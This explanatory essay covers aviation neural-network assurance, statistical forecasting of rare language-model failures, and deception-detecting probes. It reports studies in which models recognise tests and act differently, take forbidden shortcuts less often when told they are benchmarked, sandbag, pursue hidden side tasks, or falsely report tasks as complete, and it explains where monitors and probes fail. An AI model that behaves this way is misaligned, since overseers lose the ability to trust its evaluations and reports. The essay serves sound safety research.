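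### Accuracy between the recorded points

A local proof covers only the neighbourhood of one recorded input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues replaced properties of the whole input space with local versions around the test points, and left to future work the question of how well the local properties represent the global ones. If the test points come from ten bearings, hundreds of successful checks still provide little evidence about how the estimator will behave on an eleventh bearing.

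A developer can cover the whole input domain when the inputs are very simple. MathWorks describes a Collins method that divides the input space into regions and proves that the network's error stays below a threshold in each. Five inputs with ten ranges each give 100,000 regions, which is feasible if each proof is quick, but 400 inputs with only two ranges each give about 10¹²⁰. The real data occupy a tiny part of that space, but somebody would have to define that part precisely before a solver could cover it.

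The method also requires a known correct answer for every region. Developers of collision avoidance networks know these answers because the networks imitate existing lookup tables, but nobody knows the true remaining life of a bearing whose readings fall between two recorded cases.

The alternative is a statistical generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model may do on new cases than on the cases already measured. Suppose an error means that the estimate is more than 50 hours too long. One standard bound holds with 95% confidence if the n bearings are independent and come from the same source as future ones:

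true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. If the developer finishes the network before testing it on new bearings, N is 1. If the developer measures the error rate on the training bearings, N has to include every possible setting of the weights. A network with 60,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2^1,920,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 1.33 million.

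| Independent bearings | Margin when testing on new bearings | Margin when using the training bearings |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 22 points | 14,400 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 2,600 points |
| 1 million | 0.12 points | 82 points |
| 67 million | 0.015 points | 10 points |

The margins are in percentage points, so any margin above 100 is meaningless. If the estimator made no errors on 32 new bearings, as many as in Paderborn's dataset, this formula would give an upper bound of 22% on its error rate. The exact formula behind the rule of three, which is tighter when there are no errors, would give about 9%. The same 32 bearings would give no useful guarantee if the developer had also trained the estimator on them.

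Researchers have developed tighter bounds than this one, but developers can misread those too. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), the summary of a research project for EASA, warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who relied on such a measure could choose the worse of two networks.

### Whether the domain includes the dangerous failures

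Even a perfect bound would apply only to bearings like those in the data. An operating domain defined by speed, load and temperature could easily have included the last flight of the helicopter LN-OJF, because a part can stay within those ranges and still develop an unforeseen kind of crack.

A stability proof could guarantee the wrong answer if a new kind of damage changes the readings so little that they stay within the range the proof covers around a healthy recording. The network's estimate must then stay close to its estimate for the healthy recording, so it will miss the damage.

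Cofer lists among the available tools a monitor that developers can add to warn when inputs are unlike the training data. Like the helicopter anomaly detectors, it cannot flag a fault that leaves the readings looking normal.

A simpler model doesn't solve this problem either. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) presents an engine-life model with 333 rules, designed so that a solver could verify it, though no one has yet run a solver on it. One of its properties concerns the point at which the model's own damage estimate reaches a limit, and the paper acknowledges that this property does not cover a failure the model doesn't register.

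Evidence about failures missing from the data has to come from outside the network, such as from analyzing how the bearing can break or examining rejected parts in a laboratory.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA's term for the wider body of evidence is learning assurance, meaning the documented steps by which a developer shows that a trained model meets its requirements. Ordinary aviation software follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's version is shaped like a W because engineers verify the model twice, once after training and again after installing it in the product. For the bearing estimator, the main steps would be:

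1. Define what the estimator must do and the operating domain in which it must do it.
2. Collect bearing data, and check that they are complete and representative of that domain.
3. Train the network, then verify its accuracy, stability and behaviour on new bearings.
4. Convert the network into software for the target computer, and verify that it has kept those properties.
5. Have the data and training checked independently, and test the whole system against the original requirements.

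Conversion is a separate step because the installed network may run on different hardware or use less precise arithmetic. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report with the Swiss company Daedalean, stresses that the model's performance guarantees must still hold after conversion.

The process does not always specify how to demonstrate what it requires. To find suitable methods, EASA launched the MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval) in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They studied data quality, generalisation and robustness, using three aviation systems: a speech recogniser for air traffic control, a detector of aircraft damage and a collision avoidance network for drones.

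The second step was the weakest. Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods helped organise an expert's review but could not replace it. This matters for bearings because a rare type of damage can be missing from the data without worsening any standard measure of data quality.

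MLEAP also found that splitting data poorly is a common mistake. The independent data check in the W-shaped process is a good opportunity to catch bearings that appear in both the training and test sets, provided the reviewer knows which recording came from which bearing.

### Rules and standards still in progress

EASA published an AI roadmap in February 2020 and its first guidance on machine learning, which covered systems that assist people, in December 2021. The second issue, from March 2024, added systems that work with people as a team. These concept papers indicate what EASA expects to accept, but they are not regulations. EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

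Industry is writing a more detailed standard through a joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE, an American one. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee consulted on a draft in 2025 and aimed to finish it in 2026. In the keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov (2026) still described it as under development.

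Europe and the United States are therefore working on the same standard, but they have put their effort into different ways of arguing that a system is safe. EASA's guidance sets objectives for each stage of development. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has sponsored work on a more flexible approach called Overarching Properties. A developer using it has to argue that the finished product has three properties:

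- Intent: the specified behaviour is what users and the public actually need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm.

The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies this approach to a learned system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. DAL A is the strictest design assurance level in aviation and covers systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

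The case for the American approach is that nobody yet knows which development steps make a neural network safe, so a fixed list could require a lot of work that proves little. The case for the European approach is that a list makes it harder to leave something out and makes two assessors more likely to reach the same decision. For the bearing estimator, I think the argument about intent is the more valuable part, because the developer has to say which failures the network must detect. But a developer could write a persuasive argument without data on any of those failures.

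Neither approach establishes how much evidence is enough. NASA (2024) suggests many kinds of evidence for learned aviation components but does not specify what would be sufficient at each level of criticality, or how to determine that level.

The level matters because Cofer suggests starting with systems that are either simple or low in criticality. A simple system has a few well-defined numerical inputs, so developers may be able to verify it thoroughly enough even for the strictest level. The bearing estimator has at least 400 inputs and doesn't obviously qualify as simple, so the best argument for approving it early is that an error would do little harm.

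That is reasonable if mechanics keep all existing inspections and use the estimate only to order spare parts early. But in its description of the benchmark, Collins also mentions using such estimates to extend inspection intervals or eliminate some inspections, and to inform pilots during flight. An overestimate could then leave a failing bearing in service with no inspection due, so the developer would need much stronger evidence for the same network.

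## Forecasting rare language model behaviour from small tests

The developer of a language model, a program that generates text in response to a query, can run 300 tests in minutes, whereas a bearing manufacturer may wait decades for 300 failures. The developer still lacks evidence about rare failures, because people will use the model far more than anyone can test it, with popular models processing billions of queries a day. If a model handles 1,000 test queries without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.3%, which allows up to 3,000 failures in a million queries.

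Language models are easier to test than bearings in one respect, because a tester can send the same query thousands of times and measure how close the model comes to failing.

### Queries that nearly fail

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a query that gets a harmless response 999 times may get a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it makes the model produce a given behaviour. Queries with elicitation probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is a thousand times more likely to cause a failure in use.

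Testers can therefore use elicitation probabilities to learn from queries that never visibly failed, much as a condition indicator can reveal damage before a gearbox breaks down. But testers compare many queries to see how high the risk gets, rather than following one over time as an indicator does with a gearbox.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that sampling one response per request can miss harmful behaviour. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

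Sampling 10,000 responses to every query takes a lot of computation. A tester can instead calculate the probability of one exact response by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its successive words, but this misses every other wording of the same harmful answer. Angell and colleagues altered each model to make harmful answers more common and sampled from the altered version. They then weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method requires access to the model's internal workings and an automated judge that can recognise a harmful answer.

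### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which GE Aviation set its gearbox alarms. It describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, and first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

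ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

For high scores, the inner exponential is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε when ε is small,

log S(ψ) ≈ −(ψ − μ)/β

This is a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. Many non-Gumbel distributions have the same straight tail, as long as their largest values behave like those of a Gumbel distribution.

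The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Calculate the score of each of the m test queries and sort them.
2. Take the ten highest, and estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries score above the i-th highest.
3. Fit a line between the scores and the logarithms of these shares.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

Call that score Q(n). By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b and

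Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints log n − b in this equation, which is a sign slip. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.001 and the highest is 0.01. These roughly represent the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 queries, and a line through the two points gives the other rows.

| Query | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
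|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −log p by two thirds. Even if the model never failed in the test, the developer should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that causes a failure in about 13% of attempts. The sign error would raise that forecast to 99%.

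The forecast depends heavily on a few queries. The same calculation would give 0.04 for the 1-in-100,000 query if the highest probability in the test were 0.005, and 0.29 if it were 0.02. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

The worst query is not the only concern. If each query i gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

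If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one produces a failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk and calculate it from the same line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these as a test and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, which assumes that −log p has a log-normal distribution.

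The forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
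| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from tests of 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

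Q(n) is the value that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n queries exceeds it 63% of the time. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would therefore be "too low" in 63% of cases, not the half that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. The method's rate of 34% suggests that it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error, but a developer cannot count on the method to err that way.

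In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that a business might give a model, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, increase the model's power. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecasts were off by 14 points and the baseline by 18. The advantage over the baseline was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

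The largest extrapolation in these experiments was by a factor of about 1,000. Extrapolating from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment of a billion would require a factor of a million, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far.

### Searching for rare failures

Testers can also look for rare failures directly. The earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared searching with extrapolation. Wu and Hilton used very small language models and simple random inputs so that they could establish the true probabilities by running about 4 billion inputs. They then estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing each method only 65,536 runs.

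Their search methods used importance sampling, the same technique that Angell and colleagues applied to responses, to make risky inputs more common. If a kind of input is 1,000 times as common in the test as in the original distribution, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The extrapolation methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal values. One method split those values into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. This works only if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

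Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both approaches did better than random sampling. But importance sampling can only weight the failures its search finds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that such searches often find no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate drops to zero.

One way round this is to approach the rare event in stages. RareTrap, a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, does this for failures that come in degrees, such as responses that run on far too long. It works as follows:

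1. Draw 1,000 random points in an abstract space, and convert each to a prompt of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test and measure the length of each response.
3. Set a threshold that the longest 10% of responses reach, and keep the 100 points behind them.
4. Make small random changes to these points, rejecting any change that shortens the response below the threshold, until there are 1,000 points again. The procedure also limits moves towards points that were unlikely in the original draw.
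5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with higher thresholds until many responses reach the target length.

Each threshold multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached the target of 20,000. The estimate was therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, from which random sampling would have found only about one such response.

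The probability holds only for the prompts that RareTrap constructs. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B model reached 20,000 tokens 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, but 0.93% of the time with prompts built from another model's. Phi-4-reasoning ran past the limit on every prompt, which would make it unusable if ordinary queries had the same effect. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A developer can still compare two models, or one model before and after a repair, by keeping the same surrogate.

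The method also needs intermediate degrees of failure to guide its search. Response length has them, because a response can get gradually longer. But if a model behaves normally until a query contains one particular phrase, the thresholds cannot guide the search.

### When the dangerous queries are a different kind

The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They ensured this by drawing both from the same pool and did not study distribution shift. Even when the assumption holds, a small test can miss a rare kind of query.

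Suppose that in the earlier example, one query in 50,000 contains an unusual combination of languages that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including no such query. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 0.13. But a deployment of that size has an 86% chance of including at least one query with an elicitation probability of 0.9. The test data would look the same whether or not these failures existed, so fitting the line differently could not reveal them. The rule of three gives only a weak limit on how common such queries are, because finding none in 1,000 is still consistent with up to 300 in 100,000.

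*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) mathematically separates the forecast error into random noise, the effect of a curved tail, and the effect of a rare kind of query that is missing from the test. Curvature can make the forecast too high or too low, but a missing kind of dangerous query always makes it too low.

They also tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In a related analysis of one small model, forecasts were on average too low when based on 1,000 prompts and too high when based on 25,000, so a developer cannot correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

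Angell and colleagues' study tested forecasts on unseen queries, but it leaves open how well they would work for a new kind of request. They had another model write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 requests, and found that rewording could change the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it ranged from about one in a million to 19%. They then split the 7,725 rewordings at random, and the scores of 30% predicted the worst-query risk among the other 70% well. But with 25 rewordings per request, almost every request must have appeared on both sides of the split, much as when recordings of the same bearing are put in both training and test sets.

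Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. However, the training prompts included the rare kind of attack, so the result does not show that the method would help with an attack nobody has thought of.

### When people use the model differently

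Deployment queries can also come from a different distribution than the test queries. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test only from the mildest attacks in the password game and the deployment set from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. A drift detector that compares typical queries could therefore miss a change in the extremes.

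The best evidence on ordinary changes in use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last response and had the new model write another. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new responses with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

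The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live product rather than from changes in use. To separate the effect of these differences from that of using older conversations, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own later conversations. Without the software differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. When they used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error across models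 rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

These results suggest that forecasts of fairly common misbehaviour lose only a limited amount of accuracy over a few months of ordinary change. They provide much less evidence about catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues also warn that if a new model has new abilities or tools, old conversations may not trigger the failures that come with them. Deliberate misuse is a further problem, because people can keep changing their queries until something works.

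Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep tracking the highest elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast. The forecast would then depend less on old queries, but a successful attack could still come before the update.

### When the model recognises a test

A language model may respond differently to a query that looks like a test, whereas a bearing vibrates the same way whether or not anyone is evaluating the detector. If the model does respond differently, the elicitation probabilities from the test are wrong for deployment, even if the queries are about the same subject.

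Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as one or the other. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. Williams and colleagues found an even clearer separation with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

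The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

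*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so tests can exaggerate a risk as well as hide it. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

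A small experiment on a newer model found a large effect in the more dangerous direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the share only from 57% to 53%. These findings come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

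The 34% and 7% are estimates of the elicitation probability of the same task with and without one sentence. A fall of that size would also lower a forecast. If a model were five times less likely to fail on every test query than on the same query in real use, the two measured probabilities in the earlier example would be 0.0002 and 0.002 instead of 0.001 and 0.01, and the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would drop from 0.13 to 0.04. Developers could correct for the effect if they knew its size, but often they don't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

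If a model fails only when it does not recognise a test, and it recognises every test, the results contain none of the cases in which it could fail, so reweighting cannot correct them. More realistic tests may reduce this problem. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, three measures of test recognition were all within 2.6-fold of their rates in real use. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Artificial scenarios can provide that chance, but in those used in the same study to test for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of cases. The rate in real conversations was 0.12%.

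## Deception detectors tested on planted examples

A deception detector uses a language model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer produces while the model writes, to score the risk that a response is deceptive. It has hardly any natural examples of deception to learn from, so researchers plant examples by telling or training models to deceive, much as engineers damage gearboxes on purpose to get vibration readings from faulty ones.

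### How a linear probe works

The standard detector is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the activations from one layer. For each token, it computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are the activations. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b that best separate honest examples from deceptive ones.

The best-known probe comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on detecting strategic deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the training method:

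1. Take simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Enter each statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations for every token except the last five, so that the probe can't simply check whether the finished statement is true.
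4. Fit the probe to tell which instruction came before the statement.

The response has the same wording in both cases, and the model does not generate it. The probe therefore learns from the difference between two instructions, and its training data contains no examples of a model that decided to deceive someone.

The probe averages its scores over a whole response and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold. Developers set the threshold using the probe's scores on ordinary conversations. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduces the probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, uses 1,000 of these conversations. Setting the threshold so that ten of the 1,000 responses score above it gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

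Goldowsky-Dill's test scenarios included role play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip, and its boss later asks whether it had inside information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses some of these data and has another language model label each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous. It leaves out the ambiguous responses, which makes the test cleaner and probably easier.

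Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 for the original probe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, cite a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly. The code set it at the score that 1% of all tokens from the ordinary conversations exceeded, when it should have averaged the scores within each response first. Correcting the threshold lowered detection on the role-play set from 96% to 73.2%.

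Since the probe was the same, the corrected threshold must have been higher, so the original one flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. This can happen because pooling tokens gives long responses more weight. For example, if five of 100 ordinary responses are short and score high, they may contain less than 1% of the tokens, so a threshold that only 1% of tokens exceed can still flag all five.

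### If one response in a million is deceptive

Suppose a model gives 100 million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. At the corrected threshold, the probe catches about 73 of them and raises about a million false alarms, so about one alarm in 13,700 is real. Even at the original 96% detection rate, about one alarm in 10,400 would be real.

At a detection rate of 73.2%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 1.4 million for half the alarms to be real. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 4.1 million honest responses without a false alarm. That test is feasible, because honest responses are plentiful. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also reduces detections, and the AUROC does not show by how much.

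Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, give an example of how large the loss can be. They had AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, in simulated apps, and put them under pressure with faulty tools or conflicting orders. A language model then checked what each agent told the user against the record of what the agent had done. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini models.

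| False-alarm rate per neutral turn | Deceptive runs detected, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 |
| 2% | 21 |
| 5% | 37 |

At the strictest of these thresholds, the probe missed four fifths of the deceptive runs, and its false-alarm rate was still thousands of times too high for a base rate of one in a million. Zhang and colleagues fed the finished transcripts to a different model and ran the probe on that model's activations, so the probe may have detected signs of a false report in the text rather than anything specific to the model that wrote it.

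The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest responses the tester uses. Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. In one scenario, it flagged a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who told the truth about a software fault. Testers who set a threshold on ordinary requests learn little about how often such alarms would occur in a service that people use to write novels.

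### Scenarios left out of training

Keeping an entire kind of deception out of the training data is the equivalent of a unit-wise split for bearings. Natarajan and colleagues did this with ten datasets and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. On sandbagging it was 0.518, barely better than guessing. When they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a researcher who ran only this second test would overestimate how well probes detect kinds of deception they weren't trained on.

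In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same pattern in a Mistral model. For each of four kinds of lie, the table shows the AUROC of a probe trained on other material and of one trained on examples of that kind.

| What the model lies about | Trained on other material | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| What it is, for example a human or an AI | 0.84 | 1.00 |
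| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about hazardous science | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The comparison is not exact, because the probes in the last column also read the model's activations on a follow-up question. Still, an AUROC of 0.13 means that honest answers scored higher than lies 87% of the time. Reversing the probe's scores would make it a good detector, but the tester would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to reverse them.

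Developers can get better results by matching the probe to the deception they expect, but this helps little with kinds of deception nobody has thought of. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. When they instead used a small separate sample to pick one probe for all ten datasets, the average rose only to 0.721.

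### Whether planted deception is the right kind

A more basic objection is that many of the labels may be wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

Some planted deception may be closer to a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice might work like this. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to believe. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change what the target of the deception believes and see whether the behaviour changes too.

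Role play raises another doubt, since a model that says false things in character may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its posture and racing pulse. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider trading scenario has the same weakness.

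A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and struggled to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief, the answer "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie. Training can also change what a model believes, or it can produce a reflexive answer.

If reflexes and role play have no internal signature in common with strategic deception, a detector's good results on them are weak evidence that it will work in the dangerous case. Testing on them could also lead a developer to discard a detector that works perfectly on strategic deception but ignores reflexes and role play.

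Ordinary labelling errors add to the problem. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check a dataset in which models give wrong answers to questions about hazardous science, apparently to avoid helping with a weapon. The checking model's judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies, partly because the exam questions behind the dataset often had wrong or ambiguous answers. The third row of the table above comes from the same kind of test, so bad labels may partly explain its low score.

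### Testing for belief instead of intent

One reply is that a detector doesn't have to recognise intent. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. It usually relies on evidence in the conversation. If a tool's output shows that a test failed and the model then tells the user it passed, a labeller can classify the statement without having to explain the model's motives.

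Smith and colleagues thought this approach promising but pointed out that it still requires knowing what the model believes. It also doesn't cover deception by true statements. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, a user asked an agent to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. The agent added the songs but skipped the removals, then marked the task complete and reported only the additions, and every statement in such a report can be true.

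Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and tested directly for the corresponding beliefs by checking whether they also affected other tasks. For example, some models had learned that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. When such a model translated a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery into French, it chose feminine endings. Those endings are better evidence of a belief than the denial alone, but the test only works for beliefs that researchers can find some way to reveal.

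On these models, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.91 on lies that a prompt had asked for. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it didn't flag, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. If its false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of the lies. The standard probe also did badly on a model that was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so training the model can't fully explain the poor results. Cooney and colleagues had trained a second probe on answers to the question "did you lie?". It did well on the prompted version and much worse on the trained one, so training the model probably was the main reason for that probe's poor results.

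Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes. They still consider the detectors useful alongside other auditing tools, where it doesn't matter much whether a detector responds to lying or to something that tends to accompany it. That is a fair defence of using probes, but it doesn't justify claiming a known detection rate.

### The strongest results so far

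Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that earlier probes were too simple and trained on too little data. They collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, half of them containing a knowing falsehood, and trained several kinds of probe, some of which combine activations from many tokens and layers. They then tested the probes on AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios where the agent is given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. None of the 14 scenarios was in the training data.

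After each action, the method inserts a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". The probe's best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest competing monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning and took far more compute to run. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than monitors of that kind.

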